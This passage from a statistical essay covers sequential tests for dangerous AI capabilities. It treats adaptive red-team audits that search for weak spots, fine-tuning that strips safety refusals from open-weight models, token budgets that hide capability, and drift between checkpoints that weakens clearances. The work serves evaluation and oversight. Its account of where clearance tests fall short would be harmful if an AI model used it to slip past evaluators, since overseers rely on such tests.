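### Why uniform sampling is hard to beat

Hsu and Shekhar compared the sampling rules on simulated banks of 500 questions, counting the trials needed to reach a given interval width. Even when the gamblers were given the true success rates, the betting construction did much worse with the growth-based rule than with uniform sampling. The reverse information projection usually needed fewer trials than the betting construction, but uniform sampling was competitive there too.

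In a second experiment, they used predictions instead of true rates and simulated five kinds of new model, with average scores from 16% to 94%. No sampling rule was best for all five, but the betting construction with uniform sampling was competitive in every case. Each setting had only 16 runs, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about the error rate and small differences between rules.

Wu and colleagues measured their fivefold gain against a different baseline, which is why these results seem to conflict with it. Their uniform baseline used no predictions, so the fivefold gain combines the benefit of predicting results with the benefit of choosing questions adaptively. Hsu and Shekhar's uniform rule kept the predictions, so their comparison measures only the benefit of choosing questions adaptively.

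In the example with rates of 60% and 20%, the variance of a score is 0.240 with uniform sampling and no predictions. Accurate predictions reduce it to 0.200. Adding the ideal sampling rule, which chooses each question in proportion to √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], lowers it only slightly further, to 0.198, because the rule is almost uniform here and gives 55% of trials to the half with the 60% rate.

Choosing questions helps much more when most results are nearly certain. If a model always fails 90% of the questions and succeeds half the time on the rest, the ideal rule never runs the questions the model is sure to fail, which reduces the variance tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.0025. But in a dangerous-capability test, a new ability might first appear on the questions that every earlier model failed. A tester should therefore keep running some of them, though each unexpected success will count more heavily if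 there are fewer runs.

Wu and colleagues also found that choosing questions carefully helped most when the budget was small. Their method gave narrower intervals than a simpler method using the same predictions when the budget was below about 10% of the bank, but wider intervals at larger budgets. The best version of the simpler method sampled almost uniformly.

Uniform sampling with predictions is probably the sensible default for a first sequential test of a dangerous capability, because it is easy to audit and keeps the weights equal. Before adopting a more selective rule, evaluators should check that it needs fewer questions on stored results from earlier models.

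### From an interval to a verdict

As before, the tester can stop once the whole interval lies on one side of τ. Hsu and Shekhar's software checks only a grid of a few hundred possible averages, and they warn that this shortcut isn't strictly valid in general.

The tester can reach a threshold verdict without the grid by applying the betting construction only at m = τ. This uses the earlier pair of gamblers, one who bets only that the average is higher than τ and one who bets only that it is lower. The first gambler's game is fair or unfavourable whenever the average is at most τ, and the second's is whenever the average is at least τ, so the usual amounts for alarm and clearance apply.

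If the question bank is small, the tester can also settle a close case by running every question. Distinguishing an average of 8% from a threshold of 10% takes thousands of independent trials, while a full pass through a bank of 500 questions takes only 500 runs and gives the exact average if the model's results never vary between runs. If they do vary, the tester can make further complete passes, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs of the same question.

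### One average or several

A question bank often divides naturally into *strata*, such as types of attack, languages or levels of difficulty. A low average across the bank can hide a dangerously high success rate in one stratum. If a model succeeds 45% of the time on one of five equally weighted types of attack and never on the others, its average is 9%, and a correct test of the average against a 10% threshold will clear the model.

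A tester who wants only the average should pool the results. Hait compares a pooled design with a stratified one. In the pooled design, the tester draws a stratum at random by weight for each trial and puts all the results into one confidence sequence. In the stratified design, the tester keeps a separate confidence sequence for each of J strata, each with an error level of δ/J, and combines the intervals. For J similar strata with equal weights, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, so a verdict on the average takes at least about J times as many trials.

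Hait simulated a test of which of two systems had the higher average across four strata. The pooled design stopped after a median of 965 trials, while the best stratified design took 4,520. One design checked its results every 10 trials and the other every 40, but that explains little of the gap. Giving more trials to the noisier strata reduced the pooled design's median to 765. The same change made the test slower on stored results from a real benchmark, so the best sampling rule depends on the data in pooled tests too.

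The extra trials are worth paying for when the policy sets a threshold for each stratum, or when someone may want to change the weights later. If a model is safe only when every stratum is below τ, each stratum can have its own clearance test at the full error level, as in the earlier search for any dangerous task. (Looking for weak subgroups that nobody defined in advance is a different problem.)

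People who disagree about the weights can also agree on a short list of weightings before the test, and the tester can use every trial to update a separate confidence sequence for each. Hait shows that the tester can clear the model under all the weightings without dividing δ. If the same test can also raise an alarm when the model is above τ under all of them, Hait divides δ between the two verdicts.

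The amount of extra testing this requires depends on how different the weightings are. Suppose there are two strata, and one side proposes weights of 50% and 50% while the other proposes 80% and 20%. If the tester gives about 62% of trials to the first stratum and 38% to the second, no result has to count more than 1.3 times under either weighting.

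## Audits that search for weak spots

The methods described so far start from a list of tasks or a bank of questions. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find out what they can get it to do, often have neither. They try something, look at the result, think of something better, and stop when they run out of ideas or time.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study what anyone can conclude from such an audit. They focus on ordinary failures, such as wrong answers, but their method also applies to dangerous capabilities. It lets a red-teamer who finds a weak spot prove it with the usual error guarantee, though one who finds nothing can conclude much less.

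### Two hypotheses that can both be false

Zhou and colleagues score answers so that higher is better, and call a subgroup of inputs a failure mode if the system's average score on it is below a standard, q. For a dangerous capability, we count hazardous successes instead. Let the *hazard rate* h(S) be the model's average success rate on the items in subgroup S, and let τ = 1 − q be the highest acceptable hazard rate. A standard of at least 85% correct answers then becomes a hazard rate of at most 15%.

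The *model's hypothesis* is that it has no weak spots:

h(S) ≤ τ for every subgroup S that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs.

The *auditor's hypothesis* is about the search. If the auditor draws trial t from subgroup Sₜ, the hypothesis is that

for some k ≤ m, h(Sₜ) > τ for every t ≥ k.

The auditor chooses a search budget of m trials in advance. The search will settle on weak spots within those m trials and stay there.

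Both hypotheses can't be true, because a search can't settle on a weak spot that doesn't exist. But both are false if the model has a weak spot and the search misses it:

| | Search settles on weak spots | Search does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a weak spot | only the auditor's hypothesis is true | both are false |
| Model has none | impossible | only the model's hypothesis is true |

An *asymptotically consistent* auditor closes this gap. Whenever a weak spot exists, the hazard rates of the subgroups it picks converge to a value above τ. Zhou and colleagues prove that for such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit. If the hazard rates converge to a value above τ, the model must have a weak spot, and the converse holds by the definition of consistency.

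The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the definition, which is hard to satisfy. The auditor has to explore widely enough to find any weak spot that covers a share ε of the inputs, and then stop exploring permanently, since a search that keeps returning to safe subgroups does not converge. Zhou and colleagues point to several strategies with suitable convergence results, such as sampling at random while training a predictor of the scores, or using a bandit algorithm that looks for the worst subgroup. But these results are for a search that never ends, and a real audit may end after 250 trials without finding the weak spot.

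### Betting on the next attempt

Zhou and colleagues test the model's hypothesis with a likelihood-ratio e-process. The gambler picks a hazard rate r above τ and multiplies the money by r/τ after each hazardous success and by (1 − r)/(1 − τ) after each failure. As before, the gambler carries the same money from task to task, but now there is no list of tasks. The auditor can follow hunches, earlier results or a colleague's advice, as long as they pick the subgroup before seeing the result and draw the item from it at random.

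Suppose a red-teamer is testing whether a model can exploit software flaws, with τ at 10% and r at 30%. Each success multiplies the money by 3 and each failure by 0.78. The first four attempts, on four different kinds of flaw, all fail. The fifth, on a flaw in a website's file-upload form, succeeds, so the red-teamer keeps drawing flaws of that kind:

| Trials | Kind of flaw | Results | Money, betting on 30% | Money, adaptive bet |
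|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | a new kind each time | 4 failures | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 5 | file upload | success | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| 6–10 | file upload | 3 successes, 2 failures | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| 11–12 | file upload | failure, then success | 41.8 | 22.0 |

At the 5% error level, the red-teamer can raise the alarm after trial 12, when the money passes 20.

The fixed bet did well here because 30% was a good guess. A gambler who bet on 15% throughout would have only 5.1 units after the same 12 trials. The adaptive version avoids the guess by replacing r with an estimate from the earlier trials. Zhou and colleagues take a weighted average of several candidate rates and shift the weight towards those that have best predicted the results so far. The last column of the table uses candidates of 20%, 50% and 80% with equal starting weights. The estimate starts at 50%, falls to 24% after the four failures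 and is 38% by the last trial. The game stays fair because the estimate used for each trial never includes that trial's result.

The gambler lost nearly two-thirds of the money on the four early failures, before the search had found anything. Another version divides the stake among possible starting times, so that part of it is first bet on trial 5. The same idea helps when a model changes during testing.

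The alarm shows that the model's hazard rate is above 10% on at least one of the subgroups tried. File uploads seem the most likely one, but the red-teamer singled them out because of their results, so the alarm's guarantee doesn't cover that choice. To show with the same guarantee that the rate on file uploads is above 10%, the red-teamer could start a new gambler on file uploads alone and run fresh trials.

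Red-teamers often write their own prompts instead of drawing them from existing data. Zhou and colleagues point out that an alarm may then come from a subgroup that makes up less than ε of real use. The subgroup's small size matters if the concern is ordinary users, who would rarely encounter it, but much less if the concern is misuse, because an attacker who finds one working prompt can send it as often as they like. A tester worried about attackers can therefore test the stricter hypothesis that no prompt has a hazard rate above τ. The same bets are valid for this hypothesis, and the red-teamer no longer needs subgroups or random draws.

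### What it means to pass

A second gambler tests the auditor's hypothesis by betting that hazard rates are low. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this hypothesis can be useful before trial m. Two searches can look identical until then, even if only the first later settles on a weak spot. A test can't distinguish them before trial m, so if it wrongly rejects the auditor's hypothesis at most 5% of the time for the first search, it can correctly reject it before trial m at most 5% of the time for the second.

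The second gambler therefore starts at trial m. If τ is 10% and the gambler bets on a rate of 2%, each failure multiplies the money by 1.089 and each success multiplies it by 0.2, as in Wald's test. The money reaches 20 after 36 straight failures, so if m is 40, the model can't pass before trial 75.

The audit stops as soon as either gambler reaches 20. Since at most one of the two hypotheses is true, at most one of the two verdicts can be wrong, so the auditor doesn't have to divide the error level between them.

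This guarantee doesn't limit how often a careless search passes a model that has a weak spot. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on 5% of the items and never on the rest. A red-teamer who samples evenly from all the items will see successes in about 2% of trials, and the model will almost always pass against a 10% threshold. Both hypotheses are false, since the model has a weak spot and the search never settles on it. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis is therefore correct, so the pass doesn't count towards the 5% error cap, even though it is a false clearance in the terms used for a single task.

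Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against claiming global robustness when the auditor is weak. "Passed" means that this particular search had not settled on a weak spot by trial m.

### How the audits performed

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated whether a model answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly. The threshold corresponded to a 15% rate of wrong answers. In three versions of the model, chemistry was a weak spot, with error rates of 60–75%, 25–50% or 23–40% depending on the level of the question. A fourth version had no weak spot, with error rates of 4–8% in chemistry. Each audit ran for at most 250 trials at a 5% error level, with m set to 40, and they repeated it 100 times for each setting.

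The adaptive auditor was not given the subject or level of any question. After every trial, it retrained a small group of neural networks to predict the model's accuracy from a question's text, then drew the next question from the 5% with the lowest predicted accuracy. If it predicted no weak spot of that size, it explored the half of the questions whose accuracy could plausibly be lowest.

This auditor found the weak spot more often than two auditors with fixed sampling plans, one that sampled evenly across known subgroups and one that learned where to look from 30 earlier questions. The two fixed plans frequently passed models that had a weak spot. Among the betting methods, the one that adapted its estimate and spread its starting times detected weak spots most often. When the model had no weak spot, no method reported one, and all passed the model at high rates. The adaptive auditors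 took longer to pass a model, which is reasonable because they kept steering towards its worst answers.

The quickest alarms, after 15 to 25 trials, came from an auditor that knew from the start which questions were weak, so they show how quickly the test can raise an alarm when no search is needed. Alarms also come sooner when the hazard rate is further above the threshold. With a 15% threshold, confirming a hazard rate of 70% takes about four trials to leading order, and confirming one of 25% takes about 89. No pass could come as early as the auditor's quickest alarms. With m at 40 and the same threshold, even the largest possible bet needs 19 clean trials, so the earliest possible pass was at trial 58.

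The weak spot was also easy to find compared with dangerous capabilities. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, while the hypothesis covered subgroups as small as 5%. It is much harder for a red-teamer to find one unusual attack among thousands.

The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information on patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. The model disagreed with human experts in 12% of the 2,268 comparisons, so it would have passed a test of its average error rate against the 17% threshold. But 11 categories had error rates above 17%, and the worst reached 42%. Over 40 repetitions of up to 400 trials, the adaptive auditor sampled the less accurate categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). The same betting method as before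 detected the problem most often. Results were similar for a bird-identification system, again with simulated errors.

None of these systems had a dangerous capability, and the auditors were programs, not people. Zhou and colleagues leave human red-teamers for later work.

### Searching for as many failures as possible

Other researchers design the search to find the most harm, not to reach a verdict. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied an airline customer-service agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They recorded 824 trials across 70 scenarios, then replayed the records 30 times to compare rules for choosing the next scenario.

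Each scenario had an impact score, fixed in advance. A failure counted 5 if the scenario called for an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and involved payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking up information. The best rule for small budgets was a form of Thompson sampling that draws a failure rate for each scenario, multiplies it by the impact score and chooses the scenario with the highest result. It starts with failure rates predicted from features known beforehand, such as whether a scenario involves a payment.

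With 50 trials, the rules compared as follows. The oracle knows every recorded result in advance and picks the 50 worst failures:

| Rule | Impact-weighted failures found | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2 | 25% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 166.2 | 66% |
| Highest observed failure rate × impact | 205.3 | 82% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 215.4 | 86% |
| Oracle | 250.0 | 100% |

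Most of the improvement comes from two simple steps, returning to scenarios that have failed and weighting them by impact. Thompson sampling adds only four percentage points. The reported costs imply that its 50 trials produced about 44 failures, compared with 22 under uniform sampling, and that the average impact per failure rose from 2.9 to 4.9. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. After 700 of the 824 trials, uniform sampling had found 81% of what the oracle could.

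Failures were common in these data, at more than two in five trials under uniform sampling, so there was plenty of information to guide the search. But if a model succeeds at a hazardous task once in 50 attempts on average, the first 50 trials may contain one success or none, which provides little information for a rule that uses successes to choose the next trials.

The same search could support a statistically valid alarm. Suppose a live run produced 44 failures in 50 trials, and a gambler had spread a stake of one unit evenly over all failure rates above 50%. The gambler would end with more than two million units, which is overwhelming evidence that some scenario fails more than half the time. This evidence holds even though the rule favors bad scenarios, because the bets stay valid under any sampling rule.

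Some entries in a list of weak spots may be flukes, so a search that produces one needs another safeguard. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models investigate other models and report patterns in their behaviour, such as a tendency to draw cats of a certain colour. Without statistical checks, at least 40% of the reports were false on average for every method. Madras and colleagues then spent half of each budget on fresh queries to test the reported patterns, and kept only those with enough evidence, measured by an e-value. With 20 candidate patterns and a 10% target for false reports, a pattern kept on its own needs an e-value of at least 200, while five kept together need at least 40 each. The procedure brought the share of false reports down to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries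 on average. It controls only false reports, so a pattern missing from the list may still exist.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

After 50 trials, at least 20 of the airline scenarios had not been run at all. Clearing all 70 scenarios against a 10% failure threshold would take 69 consecutive clean trials on each, or 4,830 in total, if results are checked after every trial. Even the full set of records contains far fewer trials. The 24 scenarios that never failed had only 6 to 17 trials each, and a clean record is compatible with a true failure rate of 39% after 6 trials or 16% after 17. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few trials as verified safe, because it is unexamined.

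As with a fixed list of tasks, one weak spot is enough to raise an alarm, but a clearance has to cover everything. In an audit that searches for weak spots, that includes places the search never visited, and nobody can tell from the results alone how many weak spots a different search would have found.

This also explains why Kaur can count a hundred linked probes as one trial while Zhou and colleagues bet on every probe separately. Each probe is a separate chance to contradict the claim that no weak spot exists, so an audit meant to raise an alarm can bet on each one. An audit meant to clear a model needs evidence about what a red-teamer with a better idea would achieve, and a hundred failures that all follow from one bad idea provide little of it.

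### What a clearance would take

Sampling from a defined population with known probabilities is one way to cover unvisited places. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use this approach to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session after release contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. This chance can only fall as testers discover more kinds, so a limit based on past sessions remains valid for future ones. Their betting method lets the developer check the limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough.

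The developer may choose tasks adaptively only if they know how much more or less often they sample each task than users will, and this ratio is bounded. Reserving a fixed share of sessions for random draws from expected use guarantees the bound, but it slows the test because unequal weights force the gambler to bet less, as with benchmark questions. At the largest safe stake, showing that the chance is below 10% takes at least 32 clean sessions if all draws are random, and at least 152 if only a fifth are.

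Real data contain failures, so the method needs more sessions. On records of coding agents at work, where the chance of a new kind of failure began at about 15%, it needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10% at the 5% error level. A human or other trusted judge had to label every session. Using a cheaper automatic judge with random checks reduced the trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

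Even this would not show that a model lacks a catastrophic capability. Li and colleagues say that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from failures that are too rare to detect and arbitrarily severe. Any limit an audit does establish also applies to expected use, and attackers don't choose their requests the way ordinary users do. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts doesn't limit the harm rate under another unless something links the two.

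For attackers, measuring how well the search works is more promising. A laboratory could give its red-teamers models with weak spots planted by other staff, and count how many they find. By the earlier arithmetic for positive controls, finding 29 out of 29 would show at the 5% level that the team finds at least 90% of such weak spots. If the team then passed a model, that would be some evidence that the model has no weak spots about as hard to find as the planted ones.

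## When the model is fine-tuned between tests

When a red team clears a model, the result applies only to the weights and elicitation method tested, and both may soon change. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A pass for the older checkpoint would not have shown that the newer one was safe.

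Anyone who obtains the weights can change them. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if it already had a dangerous capability, or could gain one through fine-tuning, tools, prompting or similar techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker could almost certainly remove safety training within that 1%, so a model's refusals could not keep it below ASL-3. The standard also covered any model that was dangerous at some stage of its training, even if later training made it behave safely.

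Under this rule, the tester has to judge the highest success rate that any cheap modification could reach. The tester can try only a few, and an untried one might reach a higher rate, just as an attack that a red-teamer never thought of might.

### Scores before and after worst-case fine-tuning

OpenAI tried to measure the effect of such modifications before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then repeated the tests:

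| Test | Released model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0% | above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | below OpenAI's o3 | slightly higher, but still below o3 |
| Simulated networks, without hints | 0% | 0% |

The released model scored zero on the biological questions because it refused to answer them. A valid sequential test would have placed it below a 10% threshold at any error level, but the fine-tuned version would have been above that threshold.

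In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The improvement on the hacking challenges was within the margin of error, but that doesn't show that fine-tuning has no effect. To rule out a large effect, OpenAI would need an upper confidence limit on the increase.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either area. OpenAI cautions that the model's hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially.

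Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, far more than Anthropic's 1% rule would have allowed for this model. The model's main training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1% is 21,000 hours, or $42,000 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 24% of the original run. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, however, the 1% rule would allow $10 million. A percentage rule therefore covers richer attackers as models become more expensive, whether or not real attackers have become richer.

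### The same weights with more tokens

A success rate can also change while the weights stay the same. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gains over the largest budgets in common use were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
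| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench hardly benefited, and AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

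In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. For a network attack, the figure with feedback is probably more relevant, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked.

On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and none completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. AISI and the company Irregular had already argued for larger budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

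A small budget can therefore make a model look incapable when it has only run out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, one model had hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed tasks. Another model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, had hit it in 19%.

Suppose a tester clears a model after 36 straight failures, as in the earlier bet on 2% against 10%. If 81% of those runs hit the limit, only about seven ended for another reason. Seven failures would multiply the gambler's money by only 1.8, far short of the 20 needed. Discarding the other 29 runs would leave a biased sample, because runs that hit the limit are more likely to involve long tasks. The clearance is valid for the budget used, and the tester should choose a budget that a realistic attacker could match.

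Small token budgets also make models seem to improve more slowly than they do. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a tester can't assume that success rates only go up.

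### What a verdict means when the rate drifts

Let pₜ be the success rate of the version used in trial t, with τ at 10%. The alarm gambler from the audit example bets on a rate of 30%, with multipliers of 3 and 0.78. As long as every version's rate is at or below 10%, the gambler's expected gain is never positive, even if the rate changes between trials. If the money reaches 20, the tester can therefore conclude that some version's rate was above 10%.

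The clearance gambler bets on 2%, with multipliers of 0.2 and 1.089. By the same argument, reaching 20 is evidence against the claim that every version was at or above 10%. The tester can conclude that some version was below the threshold, but not that the current one is.

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time for 100 trials, and then a fine-tuned version succeeds 30% of the time for 20 trials. The average rate over all the trials is

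(100 × 1% + 20 × 30%) / 120 = 5.8%.

This is well below the threshold, but the current rate is three times the threshold. If the results match these rates, the tester sees one success in the first 100 trials and six in the next 20. The clearance gambler reaches 20 by trial 56, so the tester clears the model before the fine-tuning. Although correct for the version tested, that verdict is badly wrong for the fine-tuned one.

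Drift weakens alarms less than clearances because one dangerous version can be enough to justify action. Anthropic's 2023 standard applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage of its training, which is the kind of claim that an alarm supports. The developer may still have the dangerous version, and if later training only taught the model to refuse, an attacker may be able to reverse it. To release a model, however, the developer needs to know about the version it is releasing. (If a policy concerns only the current version, an old alarm doesn't settle the matter either.)

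If a tester assumes nothing about how a new version relates to earlier ones, no stopping rule can avoid the need for new trials. Without them, the results look the same whether the new version's success rate is zero or 100%. A procedure that clears the version at most 5% of the time when the rate is 100% also clears it at most 5% of the time when the rate is zero. To clear a new version against a 10% threshold, the tester therefore needs at least the usual 29 straight failures from that version.

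Drift can also make a valid alarm very slow. In the example, the alarm gambler has less than a ten-billionth of a unit left after the first 100 trials. The next 20 trials multiply that by 21.6, which still leaves almost nothing. A new gambler who started with one unit at trial 101 would have had 21.6 units by trial 120 and could have raised the alarm.

### Starting again at every checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to run a new test on each checkpoint, with new gamblers and no results carried over. The tester then has to decide how much of the error level to allocate to each test.

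Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model repeatedly and releases the first checkpoint to pass. If ten checkpoints all have a success rate of 10%, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing one, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep this chance below 5%, the ten tests have to split that 5% among them. A developer who names a single release candidate before testing, and counts no other result, can use the full 5% on that candidate's test.

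The developer may not know how many checkpoints there will be. One solution is to give the j-th test an error level of

δⱼ = 6δ / (π²j²).

The sum of 1/j² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so these levels add up to δ even if testing never ends. The number of trials grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δⱼ). For δ = 5%, the clearance gambler who bets on 2% needs the following:

| Test | Error level | Cost relative to a single test | Straight failures to clear |
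|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 5% | 1 | 36 |
| 1st checkpoint | 3.0% | 1.2 | 42 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 1.6 | 58 |
| 5th | 0.12% | 2.2 | 79 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 2.7 | 96 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 4.2 | 150 |

The tenth test costs about 2.7 times as much as a single test, and even the hundredth only about four times as much. Repeating the test is the larger expense. Clearing ten checkpoints that never succeed takes 770 trials per task, or $770,000 at $1,000 per attempt. A developer who knew in advance that there would be exactly ten checkpoints could divide the error level equally among them and use 630 trials.

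The tester can still use results from earlier checkpoints to choose how to bet. If the previous nine never succeeded, the tester could stake everything on the tenth also never succeeding. This would reduce the number of failures needed from 96 to 77, but a single success would lose all the money. The guarantee holds in both cases because the earlier results affect only the choice of bet.

In a suite of tasks, restarting removes much of the benefit of dropping tasks early, since a task that one version could not do may be within reach of the next. If the policy counts a capability shown by any version, though, tasks that have already raised an alarm don't need another test. For the earlier invented model with success rates of 2%, 8%, 15%, 60% and 90%, only the first two tasks would need retesting. That saves just 14% of the original 4,670 trials, because the 8% task is so expensive. With an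 indifference zone from 4% to 10%, the 8% task would usually have raised an alarm as well. The tester would then have to retest only the 2% task, which used 160 of the 740 trials. (Both calculations leave out the stricter error level at later checkpoints.)

### Assuming a limit on the drift

A tester can retest less often by assuming a limit on how fast the success rate rises. If each update adds at most one percentage point, showing that the current version is below 5% ensures that the next five updates stay below 10%. With an evenly spread stake, clearing a model that never succeeds takes 158 trials at the 5% threshold, compared with 69 at 10%. Covering nine updates requires a 1% threshold, which takes 984 trials.

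The guarantee then holds only if the assumed limit does. OpenAI's fine-tuned model went from zero to above 20% on the biological questions. In the earlier Project Naptime example, better tools alone added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's success rate. If the limit allowed for jumps this large, even a model that never succeeded could not be cleared against a 10% threshold. Testing a version without refusals and with tools as good as an attacker's makes a small limit more believable, because the test then already includes the largest known jumps.

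Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a drift assumption of this kind, expressed in *effective compute*, which measures a model's improvement by how much extra training computation would have produced it without better techniques. Anthropic committed to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to raise an alarm while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern. A model just below the alarm level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern, so training could continue during testing.

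This arithmetic works only if the tests trigger a warning that early. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Its latest evaluations had also finished three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

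Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy clarified in a comment on the LessWrong post *anthropic rewrote its rsp* that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This defence is reasonable when the margin is large, but it weakens as models approach the threshold.

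The October 2024 revision extended the three-month interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute had increased fourfold or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. It used calendar time because it had no good measure of what those improvements added. In the assessment, Anthropic judged whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. It left some headroom in case customers fine-tuned the model or thieves modified it, but acknowledged that these effects were very hard to estimate.

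Testing a model every six months limits how old a test result can be, but not how much the model can change between tests. AISI had estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow 2.4-fold in six months. If growth were 60% faster, as results with larger budgets suggest it might be, it would grow about 4-fold. These figures compare successive models from different developers, so they are only a rough guide to how much fine-tuning changes one model.

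Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. These triggers are more flexible than a fixed multiple of effective compute, but someone has to notice that the model has changed enough to need a new analysis.

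### Watching for a change

A developer knows when it has updated a model, but an outside tester who uses the model through a company's service may not. Sequential tests can help the tester notice an update by running a few trials regularly and looking for a rise in the success rate.

As Zhou and colleagues did for audits, the gambler can divide the initial stake among possible starting times. Suppose the share that starts at trial k is 1/[k(k + 1)]. These shares add up to 1, so the total is still an e-process against the claim that no version was above the threshold. In the example above, where the rate jumps to 30% at trial 101, the share for that trial is only 1/10,302. If the results stay close to 30%, the alarm comes about 65 trials after the change.

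A tester who knows when the new checkpoint arrived can restart the test and reach an alarm sooner. The restarted test would take about 20 trials at the full 5% error level, or about 32 at the level assigned to a second checkpoint. So a developer could halve the time to an alarm by telling outside testers when it updates a model.

If monitoring has no planned end, another option is to give the gambler one new unit before every trial. If the total after the previous trial was R, the next total is

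(R + 1) × the multiplier for the result.

After a long run of failures, this total settles at 3.5 instead of shrinking towards zero, so the gambler can respond quickly when the rate rises. Statisticians call this kind of running total an *e-detector*, and Zhou and colleagues cite work on it by Shin and colleagues (2024).

Suppose the tester raises the alarm when the total reaches 1,000. If no version is above the threshold, the bets make no profit on average, so the expected total when testing stops is at most the expected number of units added. The tester adds one unit per trial, so a false alarm takes at least 1,000 trials on average. In the example, the total would reach 1,000 about 30 trials after the rate rose to 30%.

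This guarantee limits how often false alarms occur, but one will eventually occur if monitoring continues long enough. The e-detector is therefore better suited to deciding when to run a new test than to giving a final verdict. The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out a rise in the rate either, since the rise may have happened only a few trials ago or been too small to detect quickly.

The tester can also track the *running average*, the mean of the success rates of all the versions tested so far, weighted by their numbers of trials. The clearance gambler's fixed bet already provides an upper limit for it. Let a be the multiplier after a success divided by the multiplier after a failure, here 0.2/1.089 = 0.184. After s successes in n trials, the limit is

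[1 − (aˢ/20)^(1/n)] / (1 − a).

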